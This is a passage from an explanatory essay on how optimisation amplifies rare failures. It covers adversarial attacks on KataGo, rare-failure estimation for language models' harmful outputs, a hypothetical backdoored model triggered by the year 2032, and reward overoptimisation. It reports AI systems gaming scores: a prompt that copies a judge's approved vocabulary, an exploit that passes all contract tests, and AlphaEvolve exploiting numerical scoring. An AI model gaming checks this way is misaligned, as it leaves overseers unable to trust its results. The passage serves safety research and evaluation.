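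*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) examined three defences. KataGo's developer had already added positions of the dangerous kind to its training. The researchers put another copy through nine rounds in which an adversary learned to attack and KataGo then learned to defend. They also trained a new program with a transformer, a different type of neural network, to test whether KataGo's network design caused the weakness.

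| Defended program | Visits per move | Games won by a newly trained adversary |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo trained on dangerous positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds, against the last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds, against an adversary trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| The same program and adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
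| Transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

Adversarial training worked well against the attacks it used. KataGo's own adversarially trained network never lost to the original adversary, and the copy that went through nine rounds of training lost only a few percent of games to adversaries it had trained against. But new adversaries could still find variants of the attack that worked. A person would see only slight differences between these variants and find them about equally easy to answer. One adversary beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games at 512 visits by exploiting a different kind of mistake, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones.

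The defences did make attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by FAR.AI, reports that the adversary with a 65% win rate at 4,096 visits won only 27% of games at 65,536. The win rate of the separately trained adversary in the table dropped from 81% to 4% as KataGo explored more. Even so, training that adversary took less than 5% of the computing that went into the program it attacked. During the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to defend against them, so the researchers suggest that finding attacks with less computing would allow training against many more of them.

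*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), by another research group, combines the two network designs. Tseng and colleagues describe the combined design as more robust than the standard one but still vulnerable.

In 2026 KataGo was still much stronger than the best human players in ordinary play. In July, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it by two games to one, but he started each game with a two-stone advantage. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) quotes him as saying that he couldn't be confident of doing so consistently. A month later 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a Chinese news report, quoted the champion Ke Jie as saying that people can beat the best programs by playing chaotic, seemingly stupid moves, even when the program starts with a nine-stone advantage. Ke's remark is a claim rather than a test, and the newest network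 that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, so their win rates may not hold for today's KataGo. But neither Shin's win nor Ke's remark is evidence that the weakness has gone.

### Whether enough training removes the failures

In 2018, Yudkowsky and fellow alignment researcher Paul Christiano disagreed about whether machine learning could get rid of failures like these. Zack Davis's 2024 post *Ironing Out the Squiggles* quotes the exchange. Yudkowsky expected a network trained by gradient descent to learn a boundary with "weird squiggles", places where the network gives the wrong answer to a typical-looking input. He did not expect that, by the time people tried to build general AI, anyone would have a competitive method without squiggles that a powerful intelligence could find. He wrote, "You cannot iron out the squiggles just by using more computing power".

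He would have been glad to be wrong, and said he would recommend giving Ian Goodfellow, one of the researchers behind the spheres experiment, a billion dollars if Goodfellow could use it productively on the problem. He also worried that a process powerful enough to reproduce human-like thinking within an exact boundary might not be neutral, whereas we can assume that gradient descent is.

Christiano thought that classifying every slightly altered image correctly takes a larger network, and therefore more data, than classifying most of them correctly. He expected adversarial training to work with a large enough network and enough data, and he asked whether Yudkowsky wanted to predict the opposite.

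The two predictions do not quite conflict. Christiano was discussing altered versions of natural images, while Yudkowsky meant any input a powerful intelligence could find. A network could classify every slightly altered photograph correctly and still fail on an image unlike any photograph.

Davis thought that the evidence by 2024 leaned towards Christiano. Part of that evidence is that an adversarial example made for one network often fools others too, which would be odd if each network had its own accidental flaws. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues trained a network only on adversarial examples with the wrong labels, such as pictures of birds altered to register as bicycles and labelled as bicycles. The network then did well on ordinary pictures, so the alterations must contain patterns that help to tell birds from bicycles, although people don't notice them. If so, it may be possible to train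 a network to rely on other patterns.

Davis also pointed to adversarial training, which Aleksander Madry and colleagues used to teach a network to recognise handwritten digits even after the worst alteration they could find within a set distance. Fooling the network then took much larger changes, many of which made sense to a person, such as deleting part of the loop of a 9 to make it a 4 or a 7.

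Guy Gaziv and colleagues similarly trained networks on photographs to withstand changes of up to 1, 3 or 10 in distance, then searched for changes of up to 30 that would alter the networks' answers. Two ImageNet photographs typically differ by about 130. People shown the altered pictures for up to 0.8 seconds also changed their answers, while random changes of the same size had no effect. People therefore shared some of the trained networks' remaining weaknesses. Davis, who called himself inexpert, took this as a clue that better methods might remove the squiggles, but he didn't claim that anyone had done so.

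A reply to the post argued that this success depends on two things that may be missing in AI alignment. Adversarial training needs a limit on what the adversary may do and a correct label for every input the search produces. With images, researchers get both by setting a maximum distance and assuming a slightly altered picture keeps its label. If an AI system searches over plans for the whole world, there is no obvious maximum distance, and a small change to a plan can turn a good outcome into a bad one. Asking people to judge each plan would be slow and expensive, and Gaziv's experiment suggests that a search could find plans that people misjudge.

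The objection is strong, but Go complicates it. The rules limit the adversary to legal moves and the final score settles who won, so Go meets both conditions in the reply. Adversarial training still did not make KataGo robust, at least with the amount of training tried so far. Christiano could answer that neither nine rounds of training nor the few tenths of a percent of KataGo's own training games that start from dangerous positions provide nearly enough data.

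A comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an earlier online post, offers two readings of the results. KataGo may have almost the right concepts and just a bug or two that training could fix, or there may always be another exploit however many its developers remove. The later experiments give some support to each reading. Most of the reliable attacks belonged to the same family, which suggests one underlying mistake. But training on many members of the family did not teach KataGo to handle the rest, which human beginners learn to do from a short explanation.

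Adversarial training has also reduced failures in language models without eliminating them. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), one model learned to write prompts that draw out harmful answers while another learned to resist them. This training cut the success rates of three automated attacks from 45% to 7%, from 49% to 10% and from 62% to 25%. The first two attacks use prompts that a person could read, the kind the researchers mainly wanted to defend against. An older defence did slightly better against the third attack, which succeeded 23% of the time.

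## Estimating failures too rare to see in testing

Adversarial training can only correct failures that somebody has found. If a thousand tests turn up nothing, the system may have no failures, or it may fail once in 2,000 cases. A strong search would soon reveal which is true. To know before such a search, a developer has to estimate the failure rate without having seen a failure.

### What a clean test record proves

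Suppose a system passes *N* independent tests without a failure. If it fails each test with probability *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>, which is close to e<sup>−*pN*</sup> and drops to 5% when *pN* is about 3. A system with *p* above 3/*N* would therefore pass all the tests less than 5% of the time, so statisticians say with 95% confidence that *p* is below 3/*N*. This bound is 0.3% after a thousand tests without a failure and 0.0003% after a million.

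If optimisation makes each option at most *C* times as likely, the failure probability afterwards is at most 3*C*/*N*, with the same confidence. For best-of-1,000 sampling, *C* is 1,000, so showing that this probability is at most 1% takes 300,000 tests without a failure.

| Search | Clean tests needed to keep failures below 1% |
|---|---|
| No selection | 300 |
| Best-of-10 | 3,000 |
| Best-of-1,000 | 300,000 |
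| Best-of-1,000,000 | 300 million |
| Any search within ten nats of KL divergence | about 10<sup>437</sup> |

The last figure is so large because a search with a KL budget of ten nats can reach a 1% failure rate unless *p* is below about 10<sup>−437</sup>.

The firm that sends the best of 1,000 drafts could test its sent replies instead. If it checks 300 of them and finds no false promise, the rate among sent replies is below 1% with the same confidence. This also uses 300,000 drafts, but someone has to check only 300 of them. But the result applies only to the scorer the firm used, whereas finding no false promise in all 300,000 drafts would give the same bound for best-of-1,000 with any scorer.

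Both calculations assume that the tests come from the same distribution as later use and that the tester recognises every failure. If the tester recognises only half of them, the upper bound on *p* rises to 6/*N*.

Systems with very different failure rates can also have equally clean test records. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that random sampling can't distinguish a probability of 10<sup>−10</sup> from one of 10<sup>−20</sup>, since the count is practically always zero in both cases. A search that multiplied each probability by a billion would raise the first to 10% but the second to only one in 100 billion.

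### Ten thousand answers to the same request

Most safety tests of language models collect one or a few answers to each request. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) collected 10,000 per request. They gave 313 harmful requests to five openly available models that developers had trained to refuse them. None of the requests used a jailbreak, a wording designed to get past the refusal. The table compares a single answer, built from the model's most likely word at each step, with 10,000 randomly sampled answers.

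| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with a harmful answer among 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The figures in the right-hand column may be too high, because an automated judge decided which answers were harmful. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer to 63% of requests even if the model never gave a harmful answer. The judge must have been more reliable than that on Olmo's answers, because otherwise Olmo's figure would be higher, but it may have made more mistakes with other models. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges can make mistakes.

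### Importance sampling

Sampling 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of compute and still can't measure the rate of a one-in-a-million failure. Importance sampling can estimate rarer failures by sampling from a different distribution, in which failures are common, and then correcting the estimate for the change.

We can estimate the rate of the earlier one-in-a-million failure, in which 20 fair coins all land heads, by tossing biased coins instead. If each coin lands heads 90% of the time, all 20 land heads in about 12% of rounds. That result is 127,000 times as likely as with fair coins, so we count each one as 1/127,000 of a failure. Averaging this count over a thousand rounds gives an estimate that is typically within about 9% of the true rate. Fair coins would need about 145 million rounds for the same accuracy.

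For a language model, the equivalent of the biased coins is a version of the model that misbehaves more often. Angell and colleagues made one by steering the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. They averaged the activations over safe and unsafe examples separately, then added the difference between the averages to the activations while the model wrote its answer. To keep this version close to the original, they could also blend the two models' word probabilities or let the original take over after the first few words. Each harmful answer then counts according to how likely the original model was to write it.

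The resulting estimates matched those from plain sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer answers. For example, 500 answers were enough to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000, whereas plain sampling with 500 answers would produce no failures 95% of the time. Some estimates are as low as five in a trillion, which is too low for the 10,000 random answers to confirm.

Even a correct estimate applies only to the inputs it was made for. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times, without trying to defeat the refusals, and the probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the probability that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording.

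This is consistent with the ratio limit. The worst of 25 rewordings can be at most 25 times as bad as their average, so their average must be at least 0.76%, about 8,000 times the estimate for the original wording. Multiplying that original estimate by 25 would misapply the limit, which is relative to the average over the rewordings.

Importance sampling can also miss a whole kind of failure. Suppose that 20 tails count as a failure too, so the true probability is about two in a million. The biased coins land all tails once in 10<sup>20</sup> rounds, so in practice the estimate stays at one in a million, and nothing in the results reveals the mistake.

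Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, produced this error with a small model that writes children's stories. They estimated how often a story would be toxic, then widened the definition of toxic so that failures became 6.6 times as common, and reused their existing samples. The estimate from steered samples was then 58% too low. New samples could have fixed this, but only because the researchers knew the definition had changed.

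Their own method draws only from the original model. It writes many stories at once, pausing at intervals to copy the beginnings that look likely to turn toxic and drop some of the others. Each copy carries a smaller share of the probability, so the estimates are still correct on average. With the widened definition, its reused samples gave estimates within 1% to 14% of the true values.

The method is still noisy. On another prompt, where the true probability was about 12 in a million, the better versions averaged close to that over 40 runs, but single runs typically missed by 20 in a million or more. For the same accuracy, two of the versions needed about half as many samples as plain sampling, while the steering method needed about 1.6 times as many. The gain of 10 to 20 times therefore does not carry over to every task.

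### A red team as a distribution

The methods so far need to produce at least a few failures. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the non-profit Alignment Research Center, proposes estimating the chance of failure without observing any. It builds on red teaming, in which a group attacks a system to find its failures before anyone else does. A red team normally reports either a failing input or nothing. The centre's researchers instead treat the team's whole procedure as a distribution over inputs, and want to estimate the chance that an input drawn from it causes a failure. That chance may still be one in a trillion per attempt for a team that has found nothing in a billion attempts. A developer could then train the model to lower it.

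Since testing produces no failures to count, the estimate must come from the network's internal workings. In one example, an action counts as catastrophic only if 20 internal quantities are all too large at once. If each is too large on 1% of inputs, multiplying gives a probability of 10<sup>−40</sup>, but this assumes that the quantities are independent. If the same inputs make all of them too large, the probability is 1%. The ordinary paranoid makes the same mistake when multiplying the chances of obtaining each hidden key.

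The researchers describe a way to approximate the activations one layer at a time, for example with normal distributions, and explain why it is inadequate. A network's first layer might compute a complicated yes-or-no answer from the input, and its second layer might compute the answer again and check that the two agree, which they always do. An estimator that doesn't retain how the first answer was computed treats the two answers as independent coin flips and puts the chance of agreement at 50%.

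The hardest failures to estimate are those triggered only by a condition that no test contains. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes a model that behaves normally until it believes the year is 2032. A million tests without a failure would put its failure rate below three in a million on similar inputs, but the rate could be 100% in 2032. Testers could change the dates on some news articles to simulate 2032, but this may not trigger the failure, since a capable model might notice other details that don't fit.

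Hilton suggests randomising the details that testers can't predict, such as the name of the president, so that a tiny share of the articles would convince the model. Suppose three neurons each check one detail, and the model misbehaves only when all three fire. An estimator that detected this structure could quantify the risk before anyone wrote a convincing article.

This still requires an input distribution that includes the trigger. If the model fails only when it sees the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that the red team can't solve, the team's chance of triggering the failure may be zero, and a perfect estimate of that chance would also be zero. The Alignment Research Center concedes this, and its researchers hope to solve the problem by building whatever information the model has about its future inputs into the estimate, but they don't yet have a way to do this.

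### A test with known answers

Wu and Hilton compared estimation methods on failures whose true probability they could measure. They used three small language models with one, two and four layers. They counted it as a "failure" when the model's top choice for the next token was a particular token picked in advance. The inputs were random strings of eight kinds, including hexadecimal characters, fragments of Python code, and English and Spanish words.

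For each model and kind of input, they chose 256 target tokens whose probabilities, measured on 4.3 billion random inputs, were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could use the equivalent of only 65,536 runs of the model, too few for plain sampling to give a useful estimate.

| Method | How it works |
|---|---|
| Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling | Makes each input token more likely if, taken alone, it favours the target |
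| Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling | Wanders from input to input, one token at a time, towards inputs that favour the target |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | Splits the final activations from each run into two parts, and pairs every first part with every second part |
| Gaussian Logit Difference | Fits a normal curve to the target's score minus the highest score |

The third method assumes that the two parts are independent, which lets it turn 65,536 real examples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. Neither the third method nor the fourth has to find an input that causes the failure.

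Both kinds of importance sampling did better than Quadratic Logit Decomposition. The normal curve did worst, barely better than giving every token the same well-chosen estimate. The wandering search worked better than treating tokens separately on the larger models and on hexadecimal strings, but worse on the smaller models and on Spanish words. Wu and Hilton think combinations of tokens matter more in larger models.

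They also describe a case where importance sampling is hopeless. The standard function SHA-256 scrambles any input into 256 bits, and nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output. But if we treat the output as random, we can immediately estimate the probability of any chosen output as 2<sup>−256</sup>.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found a weakness in the comparison. The original scoring could not handle an estimate of exactly zero, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody has outside an experiment. Without the adjustment, both kinds of importance sampling often gave zero for the rarest tokens, while Quadratic Logit Decomposition gave estimates that were too high. Zero is the worst error for anyone who multiplies the estimate by *C*,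 because the result is zero however strong the search is.

Their alternative is a form of splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of less rare steps. If one example in ten reaches the first level, one in ten of those reaches the second, and so on, a failure at the sixth level has a probability of one in a million. The method keeps the activations that reach each level, copies them, and varies the copies to look for some that reach the next.

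When overestimates and underestimates were penalised equally, splitting beat Quadratic Logit Decomposition on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalised much more, which is the more relevant comparison for anyone guarding against optimisation, Quadratic Logit Decomposition won because it tends to overestimate. Splitting also gave some estimates that were far too low, especially for hexadecimal strings, because it draws from a fitted distribution of activations whose tails can be wrong.

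All of this concerns a single token from models with at most four layers, but the failures people worry about involve long answers or series of actions. Hilton says the centre has since gone back to even simpler networks with random weights, which have no learned structure to find. Parulekar and Liu say that Wu and colleagues (2026) have shown that methods without sampling can beat random sampling on such networks, including for some rare events.

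### Forecasting deployment from a small test

A developer can also measure how risk grows within a small test and extend the trend. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from a query's elicitation probability, the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Much of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and the highest is likely to be greater among 100,000 queries than among 1,000.

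Extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest of many draws, says that under fairly general conditions the top end of a distribution takes one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume one of them, the Gumbel shape, for the score ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), where *p* is now the elicitation probability. The share of queries that score above ψ then follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

$$\ln(\text{share above }\psi)=a\psi+b,$$

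with *a* negative. They fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting the share to 1/*n* gives the forecast for the worst of *n* queries,

$$\psi_n=-\frac{\ln n+b}{a}.$$

In terms of *p*, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies ln(1/*p*) by the same factor. Suppose the forecast line gives one in 100 million for the worst of 100 queries and one in a million for the worst of 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6, and it keeps shrinking by a quarter:

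| Number of queries | Forecast for the worst query |
|---|---|
| 100 | one in 100 million |
| 1,000 | one in a million |
| 10,000 | one in 32,000 |
| 100,000 | one in 2,400 |
| 1,000,000 | one in 340 |

The researchers tested this on requests to Claude models for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful text per substance. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability that any single query would reach among 10,000 to 90,000.

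The extreme-value forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average (1.7 powers of ten), compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. They were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so the large average error must come from some very bad misses. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve. In a smaller experiment that checked for a telltale keyword anywhere in the answer, they were right 75% of the time about whether at least one query would have an elicitation probability above one half.

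Finding the worst of *n* queries is best-of-*n* applied to inputs, so the forecast directly estimates what an attacker could achieve with *n* queries from the same source, but only if the attacker learns nothing from failed attempts. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt or any other change in the kind of query.

Angell and colleagues repeated the exercise with importance sampling, which covers every harmful answer instead of one fixed text. Estimates for 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests predicted the worst cases in the other 70% well. But the team split the rewordings at random, so both groups probably contained versions of the same requests, and the second group was little more than twice the size of the first. The result is much stronger evidence for the risk estimates than for extrapolating to much larger sets of requests.

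A forecast over a longer range depends on the trend continuing. Suppose one query in 100,000 contains a phrase that always sets off the behaviour. A test of 1,000 queries would miss the phrase 99% of the time, and a line fitted to the ten highest scores would then not reflect it. A deployment with a million queries would include the phrase about ten times. Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts over at most three powers of ten, but forecasting from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones spans six.

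## Evidence from trained AI systems

To show amplification directly, an experiment needs to measure how often a system fails before and after optimisation, and whether the rate rises as selection becomes stronger. The starting rate matters because a system that fails often after training may have failed just as often before. The experiment also needs to test several strengths of selection with everything else held fixed, since a single rise could come from a change in the tasks or the instructions. Finally, it needs a criterion for failure other than the score being optimised.

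Showing that a failure's base rate is below one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure. The Go adversaries exploited a mistake that self-play had left uncorrected, and KataGo almost always lost to them. But they were trained to make KataGo lose, and the evidence about systems optimised for ordinary goals is more indirect.

### Reward model over-optimisation

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how true quality changes when a language model optimises a learned reward. Asking people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, called the gold model, and treated its score as the true value. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers according to which answer it scored higher. The researchers used most of these labels to train proxy reward models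 with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

They then optimised GPT-3 models against a proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning. The gold score rose at first, reached a peak and fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and shift the gold scores so that the starting model averages zero. The curves that fitted best were

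$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d),$$

where α and β are constants fitted separately for each method and proxy. The second formula has an infinite slope at *d* = 0, so it can't be right for very light training.

The best-of-n formula implies that the curve peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. If the peak came at 2 nats (about 19 drafts), the gain would fall back to zero at 8 nats (about 8,100 drafts). The reinforcement learning curve returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 drafts, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

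If the proxy had made the same kind of errors as the noisy scorer, which added independent normal errors to normally distributed true values, the gold score would have kept rising. Gao and colleagues think the gold score falls mainly because the selected answers stop resembling those the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy may give high scores to very long answers even when the extra length doesn't improve them.

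Larger proxies and more training data delayed or reduced the damage, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. The gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, which suggests that the more capable model did not exploit the proxy's mistakes sooner. The study compared only these two sizes.

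Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same proxy score, so equal divergence does not indicate equal optimisation across the two methods. Adding a KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold score at a given divergence, and had much the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

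The experiment tested many strengths of selection and judged the results by a separate score, but reported an average score instead of a failure rate. A fall of 0.5 in the average could mean that every answer got 0.5 worse, or that one in 20 got 10 worse. The ratio limit gives a rough idea of how rare the bad answers could have been before selection. If one kind of bad answer made up half the winners when each winner was picked from 60,000 drafts, at least one in 120,000 drafts must have been of that kind. A one-in-a-billion failure could have reached at most 0.006% of the winners, so the experiment provides very little evidence about failures that rare.

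The same design could measure amplification directly. Researchers could choose a gold score below which a draft counts as a failure, then compare the share of ordinary drafts below it with the share of best-of-n winners below it for each *n*. However, the gold model is a reward model of the same general design as the proxies, so it may share some of their mistakes. The proxies' scores might then differ more from people's judgements than from the gold scores. The language models are also several generations old, and Gao and colleagues considered them too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately.

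### Weights, selection and prompts

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares reward hacking, the exploitation of mistakes in a score, across three optimisation methods. Training changes a model's weights, best-of-n selects which of its answers a user receives, and in prompt optimisation developers revise the model's standing instructions and keep the revisions that score well.

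In one working system, a model was supposed to find defects, and an automated judge assessed its explanations. A revised prompt that copied vocabulary that the judge tended to approve raised the approval rate from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the share of reported defects that were real did not change. In another case, an exploit passed all 47 cases in a contract-analysis test set, while an honest run passed 68.1%.

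These cases show that reward hacking doesn't require changing a model's weights. But they give rates only before and after selection, not at intermediate strengths, and the approval rates include correct work as well as exploits. Wahi presents the cases as observations, not as a controlled comparison of the three methods.

Much of the paper concerns where a score makes its mistakes. A common explanation of reward hacking is that optimisation pushes a system away from familiar outputs, where the score is accurate, towards unfamiliar ones, where it is not. Wahi points out that a score may already be badly wrong about common outputs, so that a very small change in behaviour does great harm. A numerical example has five possible outputs and two faulty scores:

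| Output | Base probability | True value | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Score A overrates the two rarest outputs, while score B overrates the most common one. Working out best-of-n for each gives:

| Drafts | Share of e under score A | Average true value under score A | Share of a under score B | Average true value under score B |
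|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.31 | 50% | 0.31 |
| 2 | 1.0% | 0.48 | 75% | 0.18 |
| 8 | 3.9% | 0.68 | 99.6% | 0.003 |
| 100 | 39% | 0.29 | practically 100% | practically 0 |
| 1,000 | 99% | 0.10 | practically 100% | practically 0 |

Selection under score A helps at first and does harm later, as in Gans's example. The harm here comes from making a rare output about 200 times as likely. Selection under score B does harm from the second draft, and even a KL limit of one nat would not prevent this, because output a is already so common.

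Under score B, the probability of output a can at most double, so the harm does not come from amplifying a rare failure. A developer who read a few ordinary outputs would probably notice this mistake, but could easily miss the one about output e. The two mistakes need different checks, since a safeguard against one may do nothing about the other.

Wahi illustrates this with a model of a restricted prompt change, in which one adjustable number with a fixed maximum size makes outputs near one end of the list more likely and those near the other end less likely. At the maximum, the average true value under score A is still 0.60, because the restricted change can't put all the probability on output e. Under score B, the average falls to 0.04. The numbers are invented, so the model doesn't show how often real scores have either fault, or that real prompts behave like the adjustable number.

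Limiting the length of a prompt revision is also different from limiting KL divergence, because a one-line instruction can change nearly every answer, far more than a long addition might.

Developers often combine these methods, and the increases can multiply. Suppose a new prompt makes a one-in-a-million failure 100 times as common, and the developer then sends the best of 1,000 drafts. If failures always score highest, 9.5% of the sent replies fail, compared with 0.1% under the old prompt. The limit for best-of-n applies to the failure rate under the current prompt, so a rate measured under an earlier prompt may be far too low.

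### Repeated sampling with an imperfect checker

A developer may keep sampling drafts until a checker accepts one, rather than ranking them. For example, a programmer might run a set of tests on each attempt and use the first program that passes.

Suppose that 0.1% of a model's attempts at a task are right, and that the checker passes every right attempt and 1% of the wrong ones. Of 100,000 attempts, 100 right ones and 999 wrong ones pass, so about 91% of accepted answers are wrong. More sampling makes it more likely that the checker accepts something, but doesn't change this share:

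| Attempts allowed | Wrong answer accepted | Right answer accepted | Nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.1% | 98.9% |
| 10 | 9.5% | 1.0% | 89.5% |
| 100 | 61% | 6.1% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 91% | 9.1% | 0.002% |

Whether this counts as amplification depends on what counts as a failure. If any wrong answer is a failure, the checker helps a little, because without it 99.9% of answers would be wrong. But a wrong answer that has passed a check is more dangerous, because people are likely to trust it. The probability of getting such an answer rises from 1% to 91% as the developer allows more attempts.

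The same checker could work well in training because it accepts right answers 100 times as often as wrong ones. In the simple model of Rad and colleagues, training would eventually eliminate wrong answers, unless the AI system found one that always passed and that it could repeat. Repeated sampling doesn't change the AI system, so right answers stay as rare as before.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied this ceiling on two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. They collected at least 200 attempts per task from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP. They used the tasks' original tests as the checker, then used a much larger set of tests to determine whether the accepted programs were correct.

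Weaker models' accepted programs were wrong more often. Some models could not have matched a single attempt by OpenAI's GPT-4o, even with unlimited sampling, because their accepted programs were right less often than GPT-4o's first attempts. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. One accepted program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

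In these experiments, the share of wrong programs among the accepted ones also grew with the number of attempts, because tasks differ in difficulty. Models solve the easy tasks within a few attempts, so later attempts go mostly to hard ones, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong. Stroebl and colleagues give a simple model of this with figures for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. In it, 58% of tasks are easy and the model gets them right 87% of the time, while it gets the other 42% right only 13% of the time. The checker passes every right program and a quarter of the wrong ones. These figures imply:

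| Attempts allowed | Right program accepted | Wrong program accepted | Share of accepted programs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 11% | 16% |
| 2 | 64% | 17% | 21% |
| 3 | 67% | 21% | 24% |
| No limit | 72% | 28% | 28% |

The third attempt adds about 3 right programs and 4 wrong ones per 100 tasks. If a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good, the developer should stop after two attempts, even if sampling is free. In the experiments, when the harm was four times the benefit, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families.

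This study comes closer than the work on reward models to measuring amplification, because it counts failures and shows how the count changes with the amount of sampling. But the failures were common from the start, and the checker didn't favour wrong programs over right ones. The share of wrong programs rose because the remaining tasks were harder. The rise was much steeper for some models than others, and the researchers found no intuitive reason for the difference.

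### AlphaEvolve and inexact scoring

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, found that tiny numerical errors in a checker can matter a great deal. They used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and scoring code selects which versions to build on. It matched the best known result on most of the 67 mathematical problems they tried and improved on several.

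They also saw what they call a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited flaws in the scoring instead of solving the problem. In some cases, the scoring code checked a condition at only a limited number of points, although the condition had to hold everywhere.

The clearest case was the first problem they tried. It asks how large one can make the smallest overlap between a function and a shifted copy of itself, relative to the square of the area under the function. For a function *f* that is never negative, the quantity to maximise is

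$$\frac{\min_{0\le t\le 1}\int f(x)\,f(x+t)\,dx}{\left(\int f(x)\,dx\right)^2}.$$

Mathematicians had already proved that the best possible value lies between 0.37 and 0.411. The scoring code estimated the integrals numerically, and AlphaEvolve could propose any function. Eventually, it always found a highly irregular function that exploited the numerical method and got "impossibly high scores".

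A simpler, hypothetical scorer shows how this can happen. It estimates the area under a curve between 0 and 1 from the curve's height at 1,000 evenly spaced points, which is very accurate for smooth curves. But if a curve has an extremely narrow spike of height 1 at each of those points and is zero elsewhere, the estimated area is 1 while the real area is almost zero. Testing the scorer on ordinary curves would not reveal this error.

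Georgiev and colleagues say they would allow only functions made of flat steps of equal width and limited height if they tried the problem again. They had used this restriction on several related problems, and AlphaEvolve improved the earlier bounds on all of them. For such functions, the overlap changes linearly between consecutive multiples of the step width. So if the step width divides evenly into 1, the smallest overlap occurs at one of those multiples, and a computer can find it without estimating any integrals.

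This supports Garrabrant's claim that strong optimisation can make mathematical precision necessary. An approximate score was adequate for ordinary functions but not for those the search found. Another of the problems shows how a proof can make a small error harmless. The task was to fit as many equal spheres as possible around a central one in 11 dimensions, and AlphaEvolve raised the record from 592 to 593. Because computers round numbers, the calculated overlap between spheres is rarely exactly zero. The researchers accepted a total overlap below about 10<sup>−20</sup> because a proof can show that an arrangement this close to perfect can be made exact.

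The researchers did not need a proof for every problem. To measure the area covered by overlapping triangles, they used standard geometry software and checked its results against dense sampling. Two different approximations are harder to exploit than one, although a search could in principle find a case where both are wrong.

The outcome in the overlap problem is clear, but it is only partial evidence of amplification because Georgiev and colleagues do not say how often AlphaEvolve's first proposals exploited the integration method, or how that frequency changed during a run. They could recognise the false scores because earlier work had proved that no score above 0.411 was possible. Most developers have no such proven limit, and could mistake a false score that was only slightly too high for a discovery.

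### GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon

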